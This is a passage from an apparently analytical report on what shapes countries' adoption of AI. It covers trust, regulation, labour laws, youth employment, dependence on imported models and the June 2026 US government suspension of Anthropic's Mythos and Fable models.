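Experiments are better at isolating cause, though few of them concern today's chatbots. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered American university students a free assessment of their stress levels. Forty percent signed up when told that a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26 percent when told that a computer would. Later experiments in the paper traced much of this reluctance to people's belief that a machine would overlook what was particular about them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to make accurate forecasts and let them choose whether to rely on an imperfect statistical model. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its answers, even slightly.

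These results fit the difference between a chatbot and a hospital system. A sceptic loses little by trying a chatbot because they can ignore or rewrite its answer, which patients can rarely do with a diagnosis. Among people in Edelman's poll who used AI less than once a month, lack of trust was the most common kind of reason for not using it more in the United States, at 70 percent, but in the United Kingdom slightly more people cited a lack of interest or opportunity than a lack of trust.

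### Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccines are a clearer case of trust deciding whether a country benefits from a technology. Russia registered the first Covid-19 vaccine in August 2020, but fewer than half of Russians were fully vaccinated by the end of 2021. American companies developed two of the most effective vaccines, one with the German firm BioNTech, and every American adult could get a free dose from April 2021. About 62 percent of Americans were fully vaccinated by the end of that year. In Portugal, which developed no vaccine, the figure was more than 80 percent.

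*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), a study in *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries up to September 2021. Countries where people trusted the government and one another more had fewer infections, while official preparedness scores did not predict infection rates. Among middle-income and high-income countries, where vaccines were widely available, those with more trust also had higher vaccination coverage. If the link was causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40 percent.

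Trust was linked to vaccination coverage where people could get a vaccine. AI may be similar, with trust mattering only after people have an internet connection, a device and a reason to use it. But among rich countries, where nearly everyone has those, trust predicts AI use far less well than it predicted vaccination.

One reason is probably that vaccination requires more trust than using a chatbot. People cannot undo a vaccination and have to rely on the authorities for evidence that it is safe, whereas they can try a chatbot for free and see the results immediately. Governments were also the main suppliers of vaccines, while most people get AI from a company or an employer. The comparison therefore applies best to AI in public services, where the government is also the supplier.

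Vaccination also showed that governments can raise uptake without first raising trust. In the summer of 2021, France began to require a health pass for cafés, trains and many other places. Mills and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The effect of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake*, compared vaccination in six countries with estimates of what it would have been without such passes, and found that the passes increased it in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland but not in Denmark or Germany. An employer can similarly get reluctant staff to use AI by building it into software that everyone has to use. This may also deepen their resentment, since in the United Kingdom and the United States more than two thirds of the people who distrust AI told Edelman that it was being forced on them.

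### Regulation as reassurance and as delay

Supporters of regulation argue that people will use AI more freely when they know that someone is checking it. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of people thought AI needed regulation, but only 43 percent thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. People who thought they were adequate were more likely to use AI, with a correlation of 0.45. In addition, 83 percent said that particular assurances, such as human oversight or monitoring for accuracy, would make them more willing to trust a system.

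However, 83 percent of the same people could not name any law or policy on AI in their own country, so most of those who thought the rules were adequate can hardly have been judging them. They were probably expressing general confidence in their government, which a new law would not quickly change. People can also say that an assurance would increase their trust more easily than they can change their behaviour. High earners are among the heaviest users of AI, and only 54 percent of them thought regulation necessary, compared with more than 70 percent of everyone else. If regulation does bring in new users, they will have to come from the more cautious majority.

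Trust in AI regulation also depends on who makes the rules. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that in the typical country surveyed for Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 53 percent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI well, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. However, EU countries are spread widely across the rankings of AI use.

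Opponents of regulation have direct evidence that it can delay adoption. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass online blocks.

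Broader rules can reduce the supply of products. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have survived only by misusing personal data, so losing them was not entirely harmful. But small developers with useful products also had to pay for compliance, and if that kept them from releasing a product, users could not adopt it.

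Both effects are real, and they probably apply to different uses. Regulation adds few users for a chatbot that drafts letters, because people can judge a letter for themselves. A hospital buying software to read scans needs some assurance that it works, and a regulator can test the software once for every hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and a hospital buying one does not have to repeat the assessment. Slow or unclear rules remove this advantage, because cautious buyers will wait for the regulator.

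### Opposing data centres and refusing to use AI

The AP-NORC question was about how fast AI is developing, not whether people want to use it. In NORC's earlier poll, 62 percent of American adults used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally. If 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, at least a quarter of adults must both use it and think so, even if use has not grown since the earlier poll.

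Opposition to data centres is also mainly about production. People who live near a proposed site worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Protesters demonstrated across the United States on 18 July 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres became prominent in major races before that year's midterm elections. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Patterson notes that American companies have increasingly looked abroad for sites.

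A town that rejects a data centre hardly affects its residents' use of AI, because their questions can go to a data centre hundreds of miles away. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 to save land and electricity. In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, the grid operator almost stopped connecting new ones around Dublin from 2021. The two countries now rank second and third in the world for AI use.

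Blocking data centres would slow AI use if it happened in so many places that computing became scarce. Companies would then raise prices or limit use for customers everywhere, including in countries that had welcomed data centres. People who run AI agents all day would be affected first, since they need far more computing than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a week.

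## How do workers, employers and labour laws change the pace of adoption?

Firms adopt labour-saving technology sooner when workers are scarce or expensive, and people use AI at work far more when their employers encourage it. Laws that make dismissal difficult have a less certain effect, because they make a machine more attractive than a new employee but also make it riskier to start a project that may fail. Workers may fight a technology that takes their jobs, so a country where it spreads quickly may face more resistance.

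### Scarce and expensive workers

A firm saves money by using AI for a task when:

cost of computing + wage × time spent checking the result < wage × time a person needs for the whole task

Esposito and Zhang base their model of AI and employment on a comparison between the cost of doing a task by hand and the cost of doing it with AI. Suppose an employee needs an hour to prepare a report by hand, while an AI agent prepares it for $12 and leaves 15 minutes of checking. In a country where the wage is $40 an hour, the report costs $40 by hand and $22 with AI. Where the wage is $12 an hour, it costs $12 by hand and $15 with AI. Only firms in the high-wage country should use the agent, even though its price is the same in both countries.

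An ageing population can make labour scarce in the same way, because factories rely on people under 56 for most manual work. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared the adoption of industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014 with the expected rise in each country's ratio of older to younger workers between 1990 and 2025. Ageing alone explained about 35 percent of the differences in robot adoption between countries. Where the ratio rose by an extra 10 percentage points, firms added about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3.

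In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1, Japan 13.8 and the United States 8.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the gap between Germany and the United States would have been half as large if the American population had aged as quickly as Germany's.

Automation might also cause ageing, if countries with many robots attract fewer young immigrants. To rule this out, the researchers predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, long before most of the robots arrived, and estimated a slightly larger effect of ageing on robot adoption.

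Ageing did not have the same effect on computers as on robots, which suggests that it is a poor predictor of chatbot use. Japan has one of the world's oldest populations and many robots, but fewer than 25 percent of its working-age people use generative AI. The link between ageing and AI adoption could become stronger as AI agents take over whole tasks, because an agent that processes invoices replaces scarce labour much as a welding robot does.

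### Laws on dismissal

Countries with more union bargaining, stricter employment protection and higher labour taxes adopted more robots, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. They presume that these institutions make labour more expensive and so encourage firms to automate. They included the institutions only to check their result on ageing, so this is weak evidence that labour law caused the difference.

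A better test comes from the United States, where judges in many states began to let workers sue over unfair dismissal at different times from the 1970s onwards. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler compared factories before and after these changes. Once dismissal became riskier, manufacturers used more capital per worker, but their total factor productivity fell and fewer new firms opened. The economists called their findings tentative, partly because employment unexpectedly grew strongly after the rulings.

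Eric Bartelsman, Pieter Gautier and Joris de Wind found a different effect in *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* (2016). Innovative industries with uncertain returns were smaller in countries with strict employment protection. Suppose a firm could hire ten people for an AI project that has a 40 percent chance of earning $1 million and a 60 percent chance of losing $400,000. The expected gain is $160,000. If the firm would have to pay $5,000 to dismiss each person after a failure, the expected gain falls to $130,000. If it would have to pay $40,000 each, the project has an expected loss of $80,000 and the firm will not start it.

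Dismissal laws may therefore push firms towards machines with predictable savings and away from experiments. Strict protection is more likely to discourage a firm from rebuilding a claims department around AI agents than from buying a chatbot subscription, which it can cancel within a month without dismissing anyone.

Strong job protection does not necessarily stop automation. Germany installed far more robots per worker than the United States, yet Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that German workers in the most affected industries were more likely than others to stay with their employer. Firms gave many of them new tasks and hired fewer young people.

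### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Farm labourers in England responded violently when threshing machines took away much of their income. Threshing grain by hand, to separate it from the chaff, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter earnings. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and a horse-powered one made each worker about five times as productive. In 1830 labourers began to burn barns and break machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties.

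*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) maps threshing machines across 9,674 parishes, using 60 regional newspapers and a set of farm surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 percent of those without them. The two groups might have differed in other ways, so the paper also compares soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers mostly grew on light soil. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots, but they had been no more violent than other parishes before 1830.

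The opportunity to find other work greatly weakened the link between machines and riots. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where workers could leave for another job, the link was only a third as strong as in the rest.

It is harder to show that the riots slowed adoption. The 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the use of new technology and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in areas with riots. The 2020 published article leaves this out. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in 1969 that threshing machines did not return on their old scale, so a slowdown is plausible. But farmers may also have stopped advertising machines that could attract a mob, which would make adoption look slower in newspaper records than it was.

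### Bargaining over AI

Modern workers can usually bargain over how employers use a technology instead of destroying it. Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The contract that ended the strike lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but studios cannot require it and must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. Studios also cannot use AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay.

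Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won stricter limits on automation after a three-day strike in October 2024. Their new contract rules out fully automated terminals and lets employers add partly automated equipment only after agreeing staffing levels with the union. Dockworkers in Rotterdam, which opened its first automated container terminal in 1993, went on strike over automation in 2016 and won a temporary guarantee against forced redundancies instead of a ban on machines. Dutch unions may have found automation easier to accept because they could protect their members' jobs in another way.

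In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. A 2021 law also lets the council bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court allowed a company to let its staff use ChatGPT without the council's consent. The employees used their own accounts through a web browser, so the company could not see what they were doing. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, France, suspended a company's trial of new AI tools until the company had finished consulting its works council.

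These rules barely affect an employee who opens a chatbot in a browser, but they can delay a system that a company builds into its own software. The delay may still be worthwhile if staff then cooperate. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that German workplaces with a works council generally had less digital technology than similar workplaces without one. But where many employees did physically demanding work, works councils seemed to encourage new technology, probably because it made those jobs easier.

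### Encouragement in Danish workplaces

Employers influence everyday use of AI more than these legal disputes might suggest. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 across 11 occupations that AI can help with, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. About 43 percent said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and only 6 percent said their employer banned it.

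| What the employer does | Workers who have used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provides a company chatbot | 57% |
| Provides training | 69% |
| Encourages use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7 percent where employers did nothing and 28 percent where they did all three. Encouragement alone was linked to more use than training alone, and users also reported larger benefits. Workers who received only training often took on tasks such as checking that colleagues followed the rules, so some courses may have aimed more to prevent mistakes than to increase use.

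As in Bick and colleagues' survey, some of the encouragement may have followed use rather than caused it. But Humlum and Vestergaard compared people in the same occupations, and the link between encouragement and use held when they relied on co-workers' descriptions of the employer's policy. A firm's size, age and productivity explained little about whether it encouraged AI. Similar firms had made different choices, so many could probably increase use cheaply by encouraging it.

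Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey to official records of pay and hours. They compared how much users' pay had changed since ChatGPT's release with the change for similar people who did not use chatbots. After two years, the estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

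Work had changed more than pay. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. New tasks included writing instructions for AI and reviewing its answers, and some teachers who had never used a chatbot now had to check whether AI had written students' homework. Chatbot users were also slightly more likely to have moved to a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

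Danish workers had little reason to resist chatbots, since few had lost pay or hours. The records end in December 2024, when most workers used AI as an assistant, so they give little indication of how people will react to agents that can finish a day's work alone.

### Young workers

The clearest warning of a possible backlash comes from the job market for young office workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of Americans to track employment of people aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. That gap was 15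 percent in July 2025.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks by itself rather than helping a person do them. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The researchers do not claim that AI caused all of it.

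Evidence from other countries is mixed. The French central bank's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not noticeably fallen. INSEE (2026), the French statistical office, found that employment in computer programming had fallen in both France and the United States, which have very different labour laws, while the industry's output was rising.

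Statistics Canada found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that employment had generally grown since ChatGPT's release, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. A later study by the agency, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI explained the decline. Youth hiring had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, though workers lost or left jobs at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations.

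These findings are compatible, because total employment can grow while fewer newcomers find jobs. It is harder to tell whether AI is responsible. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young staff more than other firms. This is the best evidence against AI having caused the early part of the decline. However, firms may still have hired less because they expected AI to improve, and the study does not cover the period since 2024, when the American gap widened.

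Firms that adopt AI can avoid dismissal laws by not hiring. A French company that cannot easily dismiss ten bookkeepers can leave their posts unfilled as they retire. Job protection then shields existing staff while making it harder for young people to start a career. Applicants who never get a job cannot strike, but they can vote for politicians who promise to restrict AI.

### Fast and slow job losses

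Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that countries face a trade-off between rapid adoption and stability. American firms can change wages, hours and staffing quickly, so they can cut costs soon after adopting AI. But if many workers lose their jobs at once, voters may demand restrictions that slow development or use. European countries with stronger job protection may gain productivity later but suffer less disruption. Patterson also expects AI in Europe to help workers more often than it replaces them, partly because of labour laws and customs.

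Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Losses so far have been much smaller. Patterson cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which found that total American employment had grown by about 2.5 percent since late 2022, but had fallen by 5 percent in computer systems design and related services and by 1 percent in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI.

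The pace of adoption matters because firms can cut jobs before new businesses are ready to hire. An established software company can use AI to answer customers' questions as soon as the system is good enough. An entrepreneur who uses AI to build a new product still has to test it, find customers and raise money before hiring anyone.

Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50 percent improvement in AI's computing efficiency, along with cheaper project starts. If the efficiency gain reached every firm at once, paid working hours would fall by 4.6 percent and take about three years to recover. If it spread over seven years, they would fall by only 0.23 percent at the lowest point. In an economy with 160 million jobs, those declines equal the hours of about 7 million people and fewer than 400,000 people, respectively. Paid hours end up about 0.3 percent higher after 15 years in both cases.

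The simulation supports Patterson's claim that slower adoption can be less disruptive, but it leaves out politics and its result depends on assumptions about how quickly firms grow. American data cannot yet test this. In data up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no clear link between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs its workplaces created or cut. Their model predicts this when AI spreads slowly, but they note that they would see the same pattern if AI had no effect.

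### Using AI and reorganising work

Strong job protection does not prevent people from using AI. France, Spain and Norway all make dismissal harder than the United States does, yet a larger share of their people use AI. Microsoft estimates that about half of working-age people use it in France and Norway, compared with a third in the United States. In Spain the share was 41.8 percent in late 2025, when the American rate was 28.3 percent. France has also been gaining users faster than the United States since early 2025, though Norway has not.

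This does not refute Patterson, because her trade-off is about how firms organise work. A student in Lyon who asks a chatbot to explain a poem raises France's usage rate without affecting any employer. Even use at work may change little. If ten clerks each save 5 percent of the working day with a chatbot, the department saves half a person's time, but in scattered minutes that are hard to use for anything else. If the department instead has AI agents process ordinary invoices and leaves only disputed ones to people, it might need only four clerks. The manager would then have to retrain, move or dismiss the other six, and labour law would begin to matter.

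French firms are further behind in adopting AI than French people are. Banque de France's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026) used the European Central Bank's survey of firms and found that French companies used AI significantly less than firms in other countries, even after accounting for size and industry. They were less likely to cite a lack of skills as an obstacle and more likely to cite data, privacy or ethics.

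Adoption is also still shallow in many French firms that use AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a central bank survey of about 7,000 French companies with at least 20 employees, conducted from February to April 2026. Two thirds used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31 percent of those had seen productivity gains. The most common obstacle to further use was a lack of suitable uses, which 38 percent of firms named. Companies expected larger productivity gains and a moderate reduction in jobs over the next three years.

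Americans use AI at work more than Europeans do, although several European countries have higher overall use. Patterson would expect this pattern, but Bick and colleagues traced most of the gap at work to differences in the mix of jobs and in how much employers encourage AI use. Labour law may affect that encouragement, since managers who can reorganise easily have more reason to promote AI, but nobody has measured how much it does.

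Comparisons within Europe do not show a simple effect of job protection on AI adoption. Dutch law makes it hard to dismiss permanent staff and Irish law is much more flexible, yet Dutch firms were well ahead of Irish ones in AI use in the European Central Bank's survey. Italy also had strict rules, but its firms' AI use was low. Management, industry and firm size probably matter more than dismissal rules at this stage, when most firms are adding AI to existing jobs rather than replacing those jobs.

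Denmark combines features of both of Patterson's groups. Its firms can dismiss workers about as cheaply as American ones, but the state pays generous unemployment benefits and spends more than ten times the share of GDP that the United States does on retraining and other help for jobseekers. Danish firms also use AI more than firms in any other EU country. Denmark is small, rich and well managed, so its labour policies may not be the reason for its high AI use. But they offer a way to reduce the risk of a backlash without making it harder for firms to change, if a government can afford to support the people who lose their jobs.

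## Can a country lead in deployment with AI made elsewhere?

A country can lead in deployment with imported AI, as Singapore and Ireland already do. But such countries depend on foreign companies to supply the models and on foreign governments to allow it. In June 2026 the American government cut off two of the best models for more than two weeks.

### Why importing works

A country that imports AI avoids paying for the most expensive part, developing it. Laboratories abroad pay for research, failed training runs and data centres, while a Danish insurer, for example, pays only for what it uses. The insurer can also switch when a better model comes out. A country that has just paid for its own model has a reason to keep using it even after better ones appear.

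Most of the workers, factories, records and customers that make AI useful are outside the United States. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, therefore expects a large part of AI's economic gains to go to other countries, provided they can get the best models. Anton Leicht and Dean Ball similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that "middle powers" can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own economies and public services. These are countries with strong economies and capable governments but too few resources to build frontier models. Ball helped write the American AI Action Plan, which aims to sell American AI abroad.

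Open-weight models give an importer more control. A firm can *fine-tune* one, or train it a little further, on examples such as past insurance claims. The maker charges nothing per use and cannot switch off a copy the firm has downloaded.

The firm still has to pay for hardware. Nvidia reported in January 2025 that one server with eight of its H200 chips could run the full DeepSeek-R1 and produce up to 3,872 tokens (fragments of words) a second. At 700 tokens a page, that is nearly 480,000 pages a day, though much of the output is reasoning that users never read. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which is easily affordable for a large bank but not for a village school.

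AI Singapore, a government programme, has built versions of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on two foreign open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. American companies also build on Chinese models. Airbnb relies on Qwen for customer service, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model fast and cheap in October 2025, though Airbnb's system used thirteen models in all. CSIS points out that some of America's success in deploying AI therefore comes from China, but surveys of AI use cannot measure how much.

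### Who supplies whom

Most people who use a chatbot use an American one. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study, estimated how often people in 135 countries visited the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services. Total visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share jumped from 3 to 13 percent in two months. By August it had fallen to 6 or 7 percent, and the American share was about 93 percent.

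Chinese services received more than 10 percent of visits in 30 countries and more than 20 percent in 11. Their gains were largest in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China. Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but Wang and Siler-Evans note that most people use free versions and never see the price difference. They also doubt that China's more active AI diplomacy influenced ordinary users.

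Later web traffic figures are similar. In mid-January 2026, DeepSeek had 3.3 percent of chatbot traffic, slightly less than Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT's share had fallen by more than 22 percentage points in a year, but largely to another American service, Google's Gemini.

Web traffic figures leave out people who download a model and run it themselves, as Conversable Economist notes in discussing the RAND study. Chinese models do much better among developers, who are the most likely to do this. Ermut's *LLM Market Share* puts Chinese models at about 7 percent of web visits in November 2025 but 51 percent of one measure of developers' use. This measure excludes developers who use their own accounts with a model's maker, so it probably misses a lot of use of American models.

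ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* gives a lower figure for late 2025. The figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and covers the weeks when the Chinese models' share was highest. Their average share over the year was about 13 percent.

Developers have also adapted Chinese models more than any others. Qwen has more than 150,000 derivatives, or modified copies, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 for Google's models, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). One developer can upload dozens of derivatives, so these counts are a better measure of which models people build on than of how much the models are used.

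Jane Munga, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that African developers choose Chinese models because they are cheap and developers can change and run them themselves, not because they favor China. Most leading American models are closed. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a model for several languages, built it on the Chinese model Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's small versions cost about the same to train and need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read.

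Munga treats the spread of a country's models abroad as a second AI race, which the United States could lose while it concentrates on the frontier. This is a concern for countries that produce models, but Ugandans benefit from a useful model whichever country supplies it, and competition between Google and Alibaba makes them more likely to get one.

### The supplier can stop

In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected organisations, while Fable was a version with more safeguards for the general public. The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic extended Mythos access to institutions in fifteen partner countries.

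The order of 12 June covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, though the company believed officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards.

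American allies were alarmed. British politician Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the European Commission said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

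More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first. Foreign users had to wait until the U.S. government relaxed its controls at the end of June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government also temporarily kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so most customers lost only their best AI.

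A made-up example shows when an interruption like this should change what an importer buys. Suppose a bank gains $100,000 a day from a foreign frontier model and would gain $80,000 a day from an open-weight model on its own machines. If a government cut off the frontier model for 18 days every year, the bank would still gain $34.7 million a year from it, more than the $29.2 million it would gain from the open-weight model. The open-weight model would be the better choice only if the interruption lasted more than 73 days a year. Using the open-weight model as a backup during the 18 days would gain the bank $1.44 million a year, so the backup would be worth keeping if it cost less than that.

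The example assumes that the bank's staff can go back to their old methods at no extra cost. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warns that a shutdown could seriously damage Europe's economy if its businesses can no longer work without strong AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A country therefore needs a backup more as it gets better at deploying AI. An insurer that has given most of its claims work to AI agents, for example, would lose much more in 18 days than one that uses a chatbot to draft letters.

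### Chips, prices and data

American rules also affect the hardware that importers need. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department considers these countries more likely than most to pass chips on to China and other restricted destinations.

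The rule exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, so American cloud companies can keep equipping data centres in Singapore without a licence, while Singaporean companies need one. Singaporeans can probably use AI as much as before, but more of it may run on American-owned machines. This matters for open-weight models, because running one domestically also requires chips.

Suppliers can also change their prices and terms. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, warns that AI companies have been selling access at heavily subsidised prices, which will probably rise as OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter fits this warning, though competition and open-weight models limit how far prices can rise. With Fable, Anthropic also began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so it could investigate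 attempts to get around the safeguards. A hospital that had promised its patients not to allow this would have had to choose another model.

Using a foreign service may expose data to foreign governments. According to Nolan's figures, the EU relies on other countries for about 70 percent of its cloud computing. A 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft France testified under oath to the French Senate that the company could not guarantee it would never hand French data to American authorities without France's agreement.

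Chinese services raise similar concerns. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 after finding the company's answers about its handling of personal data completely inadequate. An Italian firm can avoid this problem by running DeepSeek's open weights on its own machines.

An imported model may also carry its home country's political restrictions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, avoids questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer them. Perplexity could do this because R1's weights are public. Users of a closed model would have had to wait for its maker to make the change.

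### Four possible futures

The size of these risks depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) presents four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. The names of the other three scenarios suggest their positions in the table, and the last column is an inference from the two variables.

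| Scenario | Frontier progress | Gap between the best and cheap models | Prospects for a country that only deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Good: cheap models are nearly as good as the best, and firms have time to reorganise |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Mixed: models are easy to get, but slow adopters soon fall behind |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Uncertain: access to the best models depends on relations with the supplier |
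| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Poor: the supplier has both the means and a strong reason to withhold the best models |

In Chokepoint World, AI labs learn to prevent distillation and the United States keeps its lead in chips, so the gap with China grows quickly. New models also have cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and American security agencies press the government to restrict them.

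A model that is seven months behind the best one can be a good substitute if progress is slow, but it becomes a poor one as progress speeds up. An insurer writing letters may find the older model good enough at either pace, since European firms that use AI mainly complain about a lack of skills and old computer systems. The lag matters more in defending against cyberattacks, because an attacker with a stronger model may find flaws that the defender's model misses.

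The risk of importing AI also depends on how many suppliers there are. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) compares a market where models are interchangeable but still expensive to build with the market for crude oil. A deploying country could switch suppliers easily, but only among a few huge companies, which might keep prices high. If models also became cheap to build, they would be more like generic medicines, and importing them would carry little risk.

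### Building at home or together

Days before the shutdown, the European Commission proposed a package of measures on chips, cloud computing and AI that it hopes will bring €422 billion of investment over ten years. It also wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reports that the Commission has not settled how to pay for these plans, and that only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

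European researchers disagree about how much AI Europe should build itself. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models such as Mythos and should secure access through contracts that are linked to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Geiping notes that France's Mistral, the EU's best-known model maker, has fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacks the necessary power stations and large data centres.

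These objections are strongest if Europe wants to match the most advanced models. A backup for hospitals and tax offices only has to be good enough to keep them working. Sandra Wachter of Oxford suggests building smaller, more efficient models, which would serve this purpose at much lower cost. But a contract with an American company, as Röttger proposes, would not have helped much in June, because Anthropic obeyed the government's order even though it disagreed with it. The French council notes that even running American models in French data centres would not prevent a shutdown.

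Countries could take on a larger project by pooling resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that middle powers can keep some choice by working together. The German politician Sergey Lagodinsky has proposed that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

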